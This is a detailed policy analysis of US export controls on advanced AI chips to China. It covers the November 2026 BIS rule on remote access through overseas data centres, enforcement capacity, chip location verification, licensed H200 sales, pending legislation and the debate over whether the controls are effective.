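Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that a widely perceived gap in BIS's legal powers over cloud computing helped the Remote Access Security Act pass the House on 12 January 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access itself. The November rule does not rely on that power, but a data-centre company could still argue that BIS is in effect regulating a service. The company would have trouble getting a court to hear that argument, because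 Congress has exempted BIS's export rules from most of the usual law on challenging regulations.

BIS will judge applications for these data centres case by case, although headlines such as Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) make the rule sound like a ban. This is more lenient than its policy on Chinese-owned companies that want to buy chips for use in a third country. The revised licensing policy published in the Federal Register (2026) in January kept a presumption of denial for those companies. On paper, a Shanghai company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore has a better chance of renting 1,000 H200s than of buying them.

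BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", but that does not explain why it treats renting chips differently from owning them. One possible reason is that an operator can cut off a customer that breaks licence conditions, whereas an owner would still have the chips. Officials may also have wanted to keep some large rentals legal to help American cloud companies, or for use in negotiations with Beijing.

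### The five countries and the American exclusion

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the customer has no link to China. The requirement does not apply to chips for companies based in the United States. BIS says these countries pose a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

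The four Asian countries are unsurprising choices, because Southeast Asian companies appear often in the smuggling cases and Megaspeed imported many chips into the region. Brazil is harder to explain from the public record, since none of the main cases involved it. India is not among the five, although C4ADS found that restricted chips had been shipped through it to China.

The rule also restores the earlier licence requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Broadly, D:1 covers countries that the US government considers a national security concern, and D:4 covers those it associates with missile proliferation. The AI Diffusion Rule had replaced these requirements with a worldwide one, so repealing it without restoring them would have left a gap in the controls. The repeal also removes the Diffusion Rule's controls on the weights of certain AI models.

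Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in the five countries without this licence if the shipments are reported, but accounts differ on who must report them. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, writes that the American companies must file monthly reports, while Morrison Foerster says that whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must report. Both would be right if Microsoft shipped servers to its own site in Malaysia. If Dell sold the servers to Microsoft, Dell would be responsible under Morrison Foerster's account. That account is the better guide here because it comes from a law firm writing for exporters.

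The exclusion gives Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle an advantage over local operators, which must now wait for licences and may lose customers in the meantime. The separate control on serving Chinese companies still applies to all four. Oracle could send H100s to its own Malaysian data centre without a country licence, but it would need a licence under the separate control if it planned to let ByteDance use more than 757 of them to train language models.

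### The changes for chip factories

A Chinese company could also avoid Nvidia by designing a chip and having a foreign factory make it. Reuters reported in October 2024 that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer, after a chip TSMC made for Sophgo matched one found in a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security responded with a rule that presumes that any chip made with sufficiently advanced technology is a controlled AI chip. A factory, or a company that packages and tests finished chips, must overcome that presumption to export the chip without a licence.

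A notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) describes three ways to do this. The designer can be on a BIS list of approved designers, or it can have temporary status as an authorised designer. The third way relies on an approved packaging company, which under the 2025 rule could vouch that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100. A count below 30 billion was a sign that the chip was too small to be a leading AI processor.

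The November rule leaves fewer options for designers that are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where they or their ultimate parents are based. It mainly targets designers in places where AI chips need a licence, which now include Singapore and Malaysia. Without this change, a Chinese-owned design office in one of those countries might have got chips made in Taiwan even as the rest of the rule cut off its access to Nvidia's. The change also burdens honest designers. A Singapore start-up designing a chip for cars may have to prove that its product is not an AI processor, or apply for approval, before a factory will take its order.

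### A Malaysian data centre before and after the rule

For example, a Malaysian-owned data centre with 2,000 H100s might rent 1,600 of them to a company in Singapore that has a parent in Shanghai and uses the chips to train language models.

Before 19 November, the operator did not need a US licence to import the chips or rent them out. The customer would have needed one to buy the same chips because it was Chinese-owned. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains the guidance in which BIS confirmed this requirement. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

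Under the new rule, the 1,600 chips add up to about 25.3 million TPP, roughly twice the threshold. The customer's Singapore address makes no difference because its ultimate parent is in China. If the service began before publication, the operator must have a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue it. For a new contract, the operator needs the licence before the customer starts work. The operator also needs a separate country licence to import any more H100s, even for a Malaysian hospital.

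| What the operator does | Before 19 November 2026 | Under the new rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imports H100s for Malaysian customers only | No licence | Country licence |
| Rents 700 installed H100s to the Chinese-owned company (11.1 million TPP) | No licence | No licence |
| Rents it 1,600 installed H100s for training language models | No licence | Data-centre licence |
| Rents it 1,600 installed H100s for recommending videos | No licence | No licence |
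| Imports H100s for Malaysian customers as the subsidiary of an American company | No licence | No licence if the reports are filed |

The operator could bring the rental below the threshold by taking back 843 of the 1,600 chips. It would then have to find another customer for them, and the Singapore company would need another supplier or more time.

### Who wrote the rule

The announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and security policy. Normally, BIS drafts an important export rule and several departments review it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

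The announcement does not explain the arrangement, and none of the possible motives is documented. The White House may have lost patience with the Commerce Department, which was facing criticism over its handling of chip exports. It may also have wanted close control over a measure that came out as Donald Trump was leaving for a summit in China. The Treasury's involvement would fit the second explanation, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the trade talks with Beijing in 2025. BIS may have included the sentence to make clear that others had set the rule's policy, drafted it, or both.

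Who wrote the rule does not affect its legal force, because BIS issued it under the Commerce Department's powers. But it could cause practical trouble, because companies will ask BIS what "significant" or "linked" means in particular cases, and its staff will have to interpret a text that other people wrote. The Treasury's role may also be short-lived, as the provision for adding countries doesn't include it among the officials to consult.

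### Reactions

The most prominent supporters of tighter controls in Congress welcomed the rule. The House Select Committee on the CCP published a statement on 16 November, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), in which its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, called the rule "an important step" and said the most advanced American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The rule does not go that far, because Chinese companies can still rent such chips without a licence below the threshold and with one above it.

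Singapore said it was studying the details, Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. Garekar warns that the crackdown could "snuff out" Southeast Asia's data-centre boom. A slowdown seems likely, because Chinese companies are among the region's biggest customers for AI chips and local operators now need licences for all new chips. An end to the boom is less certain, since American companies can still build there and BIS may approve many of the other companies' applications.

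All five governments have a strong reason to cooperate. BIS threatens any country that tolerates evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. Import restrictions could hurt industries that have nothing to do with data centres, such as Malaysian furniture or Thai seafood. But a government that polices its data centres for Washington risks offending China, the largest trading partner of all five countries.

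Beijing has objected to American chip controls since 2022, calling them an abuse of export rules. Four days after the new rule took effect, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about chip sales, and it replied only that its position on the controls was already clear.

The day before the rule took effect, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) published *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026), which analyses the consequences for industry and for competition with China. Morrison Foerster's lawyers write that the industry had expected some of the changes but not others, and they predict major effects on a broad range of businesses. They recommend that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. They also call the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable", which could matter a great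 deal to operators who relied on the 2009 opinion and believed they were obeying the law.

Companies have until 19 January to submit comments on the rule, and BIS can revise it after reading them. As of early December, there appears to be no amendment or official guidance.

### Gaps in the rule

The rule's most obvious weakness is hidden ownership. A customer may have a British Virgin Islands parent and a Singaporean shareholder on paper, as Megaspeed did after its sale in 2023, while someone in China pays the bills and directs the work. The rule covers some of these cases because it applies to computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company, directly or indirectly, so it should include a Singapore firm that trains a model for a Beijing lab. But the operator still has to discover the arrangement, and company registers in offshore centres often do not show who really owns a business.

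Checking customers is even harder when the operator sells through intermediaries. A Malaysian data centre may lease all its servers to a cloud company in Singapore, which divides them among dozens of clients whose names the Malaysian firm never sees. The Malaysian firm could require those names in the contract, trace payments and check where users log in from. A client can hide its location by connecting through a computer in another country, so payment records are probably better evidence than login locations, especially for contracts worth tens of millions of dollars.

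The exemption for recommender systems creates a different problem, because the same GPUs can run a video recommender during the day and train a language model at night. The two kinds of work are also becoming more alike, as companies now build some recommender systems on large language models. An operator can measure its servers' power use and network traffic, but these would not reliably show which kind of model a customer was training. Without access to the customer's software, the operator would mostly have to take the customer's word.

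The US has limited leverage over chips that are already installed. Under the rule, operators that keep serving Chinese companies without a licence after February will "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a company that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips to stay competitive, but a much weaker one to a company that plans to run its existing servers until they wear out. It is weaker still for Megaspeed, which already faces such restrictions because it has been on the Entity List since 23 November.

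A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. This would be a poor way to train a large model, because the long-distance links between sites would slow training. It would work well for running a finished model, since each site can hold its own copies and answer users independently. But IFP and ChinaTalk estimate that Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad. Keeping all of those chips below the threshold would take more than 1,300 separate sites, so most of the largest rentals would still need a licence.

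Using weaker chips could be another way to avoid the data-centre control. It covers only chips that meet BIS's performance tests, so a data centre full of H20s seems to fall outside it, even though H20s are well suited to running finished models.

The rule also appears to leave out data centres in the United States. Its licence requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so it does not cover a server that stays in Virginia. A Chinese company might therefore rent more than 758 H100s in the United States from an American cloud provider without a licence under this rule, while the same contract in Malaysia would require one. American officials can inspect a site in Virginia much more easily, but the model weights would be just as easy to download from there. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap if it became law, because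 it would give BIS power over remote access to the chips.

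## How the controls are enforced and whether they work

The enforcement arm of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has 299 positions and a 2026 budget of $122 million to police everything the bureau controls, from AI chips to aircraft parts. That budget is less than a quarter of the value of the servers that allegedly reached China within a few weeks in the Supermicro case. Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the unit was "spread too thin" and should be "orders of magnitude larger" (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He has an interest in asking for more money, but the figures support his claim that the unit is too small.

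### Staff and checks on foreign buyers

BIS's main tool abroad is the end-use check, a visit to a foreign buyer. Before BIS approves a licence, an officer can check that the buyer exists and has a plausible need for the goods. After delivery, an officer can ask to see the goods. In China, the commerce ministry must consent to these visits, so it can delay an inspection of goods that another part of the government may have helped to obtain. Since October 2022, BIS has responded to long delays by restricting exports to the companies it could not visit.

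BIS had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). A year later, Kessler said there were 25 enforcement officials overseas and asked for 65. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* describes a period when one officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia. Most of the known smuggling routes run through that area.

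For 2026, the administration requested $303 million for the whole bureau, and Congress provided $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. The request for 2027 is $450 million, which would pay for 290 more enforcement agents. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said new agents would pay for themselves in fines. More money would take time to have an effect because BIS has to recruit and train investigators. GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, found in 2025 that the bureau had no long-term plan for its workforce.

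The US export control agency had lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff by spring 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing*. The November rule on overseas data centres will bring the agency many more applications.

### Penalties

Kessler also told the committee that BIS penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The three large settlements he cited do not involve AI chips. Applied Materials paid $252 million over chipmaking equipment, Cadence $95 million over chip-design products, and Bosch $36 million over sensors and car software that went to Huawei. Bosch had reported itself, and all three were established companies with assets within reach of US law, whereas a trading firm with a rented office in Singapore can close before BIS fines it.

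The cases also took years, long enough for an AI chip to become two generations old. Applied Materials made its illegal shipments in 2021 and 2022 and settled in February 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*.

The Applied Materials fine was twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum. Even that may not deter chip smugglers, who can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, a gross profit of 50 to 100 per cent. If a quarter of smuggling comes to light, as Epoch AI guesses, and every discovery led to the maximum fine, the expected fine would be half the value of the goods (0.25 × 2). That would cancel all of the profit at the bottom of the price range but only half of it at the top. Prison and seizures add to the risk, though many discoveries lead to no penalty.

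### Complaints about delays at the bureau

On 8 July 2026 Politico published a report headlined "A massive screw-up", cited in a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Several former officials alleged that decisions were late and work at BIS had stalled, which could let Beijing obtain thousands of advanced chips. According to a summary on the Taiwanese site TechNews, the White House replied that anonymous leaks by former officials only proved that the official they criticised was decisive and an important asset.

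That reply does not address whether the work was late. Other evidence supports the former officials, though they may have had grudges or disagreed with the policy. Three months earlier, Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) had described licensing bottlenecks and a lack of policy direction. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration* (2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that licences were late and that BIS had not meaningfully updated the Entity List. Members of both parties pressed Kessler over enforcement at the July hearing, according to Legis1.

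The two kinds of delay affect China differently, because a late licence holds up a lawful shipment, including one to an American ally, while a late addition to the Entity List lets a suspected smuggler keep buying.

Delays also seem to have occurred above the bureau. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) cites sources who said that President Trump had approved action three times while Lutnick held it up. If the sources are right, that may be why the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, which BIS released five days after the article appeared.

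### How chip location verification would work

More inspectors would help, but some members of Congress want the chips themselves to report where they are. In the simplest version, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

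maximum distance = 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds.

A chip that replies to a server within 3 milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of it. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could not answer a Singapore server in under 26 milliseconds. Slow routers and indirect cables can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but a smuggler cannot make it seem closer, because the signal cannot travel faster than light does in the cable. The method is less useful near the Chinese border, because a chip that is supposed to be in Hanoi could be in southern China and still pass a 300-kilometre test.

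Such a system would have exposed the dummy servers in the Supermicro case, because a dummy has no key to sign with. It would have been less conclusive about the boxes that US personnel found at Megaspeed's site in Malaysia, because a boxed chip cannot respond, and neither can a broken chip or one on a closed network inside a Chinese military laboratory. Inspectors could treat a long period without a response as a reason to visit. A stricter design would make chips stop working unless they checked in regularly, but that amounts to a remote kill switch. Nvidia has publicly rejected kill switches, and Chinese regulators have already questioned the company about back doors.

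Location checks have two other weaknesses. First, someone who extracted a chip's key could put it in a cheap device in Malaysia and run the real chip in China. That would be difficult, but a state intelligence agency is better placed to do it than a trading company. Second, the checks don't identify the customer, so a chip in Malaysia passes whether a local hospital or a lab in Beijing is using it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for restricted buyers, and tracking would make it more attractive unless BIS enforces the November rule.

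Accounts differ on whether Nvidia could introduce such tracking. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist, said its representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia has not confirmed Foster's account. But Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in. The basic method is therefore evidently feasible, though it is harder to make it work against an owner who wants to cheat.

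### Licensed sales from the H20 to the H200

While BIS was trying to stop smuggling, Washington repeatedly changed its mind about which chips China could buy legally.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Washington requires a licence for the H20, and Nvidia writes off $4.5 billion |
| July 2025 | Washington agrees to license the H20, and Chinese regulators summon Nvidia over security |
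| August 2025 | Nvidia agrees to give the US government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump announces that approved Chinese customers may buy the H200 |
| 13 January 2026 | BIS begins reviewing H200 applications case by case |
| 14 July 2026 | Kessler confirms the first H200 shipments |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia announces that it has stopped shipping |

After the H20 reversal, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025. The H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP, was a much larger concession.

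BIS required sellers to show that exports would not reduce the supply for American customers, that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips. PYMNTS also reports caps on volume and a 25 per cent tariff. Nvidia's supplier makes the chips in Taiwan, but they had to enter the United States before going on to China so that the government could collect the tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so taxing the chips on the way in was probably safer legally.

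Sales started slowly, then grew quickly. Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "very few shipments", according to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a brief from FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Washington had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

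By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which had let several big internet companies have about 10,000 H200s each but had not approved large-scale imports. As a result, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. At $25,000 a chip, roughly the price Epoch AI uses for H100s, they would be worth $15 billion, six times what Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia may not have booked all of them as sales, or the number may be too high. If it is right, the Chinese government was keeping out more computing power than ChinaTalk estimates smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025.

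Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. Nvidia also left the sales out of its forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). The halt came five days after Jensen Huang's resignation. On the same day, Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). The scandal probably influenced the decision, but Nvidia also had a commercial reason to stop, because its customers could not import the chips it had already shipped. There is no public sign that Nvidia resumed the sales after its board reinstated Huang.

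### Bills in Congress

Three bills would put parts of this policy into law. None appears to have been enacted by early December 2026.

| Bill | What it would do | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to check whether exported AI chips have been diverted | The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026; negotiators are considering it for the annual defence bill |
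| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, as it can with arms sales | The same committee approved it in January 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS power over the use of controlled chips through a network | The House passed it in January 2026; the Senate has its own version |

The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) describes versions of the defence bill from the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee, and the final text is due in December. Negotiators could still leave the Act out, as they did in 2025 with the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips.

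The Chip Security Act may also be weaker than its supporters suggest. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text, which gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism". Timed signals would meet the requirement, but so would "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who says she has no legal expertise, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice. The Supermicro case supports her argument, because the defendants allegedly had time to prepare their dummies the evening before an inspection.

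Senators from both parties, including Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Ron Wyden, support the Remote Access Security Act, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The November rule has made the bill less urgent, though it would still matter for data centres in the United States.

### Taiwan and other governments

Taiwan could do more than any other government to help the US enforce its controls, because companies there make most of the world's AI chips and assemble many of the servers. But sending an AI chip to China without a US licence is not in itself a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors have to find some other offence. In May 2026, they used allegations of false documents to make the island's first known detentions of alleged chip smugglers.

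In June, The Straits Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported that Taiwanese officials were considering restricting AI chip sales to all customers in China, probably above a performance threshold like the American one. This would let prosecutors charge the smuggling directly. The plan was part of trade talks with Washington, and the two sides had not settled the details. Taiwan does not appear to have adopted it since. Beijing would probably object strongly. *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted an expert who accused Taiwan's ruling party of currying favour with Washington.

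After the November rule took effect, TSMC, Taiwan's largest company, told staff to halt some Chinese orders for chips made with its 16-nanometre process or a finer one, unless the customer has a US licence. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) attributes this to two people familiar with the matter. Another source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November.

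BIS has meanwhile relaxed the rules for the United Arab Emirates, which Washington trusts. In July 2026 it allowed the country's government and certain companies there to receive AI chips without a licence. This frees licensing staff for riskier cases, but BIS will depend more on the Emirates' own checks.

The main enforcement step since the 21 November report is the blacklisting of Megaspeed and six other companies two days later. BIS does not appear to have issued any new chip rule since then, and no public US measure names the Ministry of State Security's alleged chip effort as its reason.

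### Whether the controls slow Chinese AI

Supporters argue that the controls work and that the right response to smuggling is to enforce them better, not to abandon them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) made this argument to Congress in April in support of the larger BIS budget.

Prices are good evidence that the controls have an effect. Chinese companies would not pay up to twice the manufacturer's price for smuggled chips if they could easily get all the chips they wanted. At twice the price, a lab's budget buys half as much computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective, said in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been.

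The small gap between Chinese and American models is the best evidence that the controls don't work. China has built good models despite the controls, but nobody can observe how good those models would have been without them. The early rules were also a poor test of whether controls can work. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that the officials who wrote the 2022 rule relied too much on connection speed and underestimated what a lab could do with many weaker chips. That mistake allowed Nvidia to legally sell the H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3.

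A few months' lead could also become more valuable. Rhodium Group put recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to do the research that improves AI, at the centre of the debate. If AI systems do more of the research, a country with more chips can run more of them at once. Total computing power, which the controls affect most clearly, would then matter more than whether one Chinese lab can manage one large training run.

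### Lost sales and Chinese substitutes

Nvidia has the most to lose from the controls. Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country". The controls cost Nvidia $2.4 billion in a single quarter, but the loss to the United States is smaller, because advanced chips have been scarce and Nvidia could sell many of them to other customers.

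American firms also report losing business in other products. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (Khalid, 2026) cites a survey of companies with licence applications stuck at the Commerce Department, in which 82 per cent said a Chinese or other foreign supplier was ready to take the order. Those companies want their licences, so they have reason to stress the competition. The survey also covers many kinds of goods, but no foreign supplier offers an equivalent to the best AI chips, and Huawei cannot make enough of its own chips to meet Chinese demand.

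Critics are right that the controls help Chinese chipmakers find customers. A company that cannot count on getting Nvidia's chips has a reason to adapt its software to Huawei's, and Huawei can use the revenue to improve them. But Xi was calling for self-reliance six years before the first AI chip controls, and when Washington allowed sales of the H20 and later the H200, Beijing discouraged or restricted imports of both. Unrestricted American sales would therefore probably not have persuaded China to abandon its own chips, though they might have slowed the shift to them.

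The controls also limit the supply of Chinese substitutes. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre processor, far more advanced than the controls were meant to let Chinese factories produce. Making such chips in large numbers has been much harder without the best foreign equipment, and Chinese designers have now lost some of their access to TSMC. American policy has increased demand for Chinese AI chips while restricting their supply, so its net effect on Huawei could change once Chinese factories catch up.

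The controls also cause losses outside the chip industry. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) traces a cycle of retaliation in which China restricted exports of critical minerals and rare earths. The benefits of the controls have to outweigh those losses as well as Nvidia's.

### What the ministry's involvement changes

The 21 November report suggests that tighter rules may make Beijing more determined to get chips. This is plausible and fits the ministry's recent addition of "counter-blockade" work to its formal duties. But the alleged effort was already under way by November 2024, while American policy was still moving back and forth. Greater determination also does not necessarily bring in more chips, because a buyer still needs a supplier willing to take the risk, and better enforcement makes such suppliers harder to find.

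If the ministry is helping with smuggling, that supports the view that the controls hurt, because its leaders would have little reason to spend effort on goods that Chinese companies could easily buy or replace. This evidence is modest, because Chen also gains politically from showing the party that he is fighting blockades, so he might run such a team even if it obtained very few chips.

Controls can be useful without stopping every shipment. Critics can reply that a state agency will always find a way round them, and it could provide money, false identities and warnings that an ordinary trader lacks, which makes paperwork a weaker safeguard. But a few thousand chips for a favoured laboratory would not solve a shortage of millions.

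The allegation also counts against the argument that legal sales would end smuggling. In a case brought in August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors allege that smugglers were moving servers with B300s, which are one generation newer than the H200. By then, Washington had been accepting applications for the H200 for seven months. Buyers who want the newest hardware would still have a reason to smuggle, with or without the ministry's help.

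State involvement would matter most for how the United States enforces the rules. Fines do not deter a foreign intelligence service. American prosecutors can rarely reach its officers, but they can reach some of the brokers, server companies and shippers it would have to use. The threat of prison can still deter these people, and some of them may not know who they are working for until an investigator tells them.
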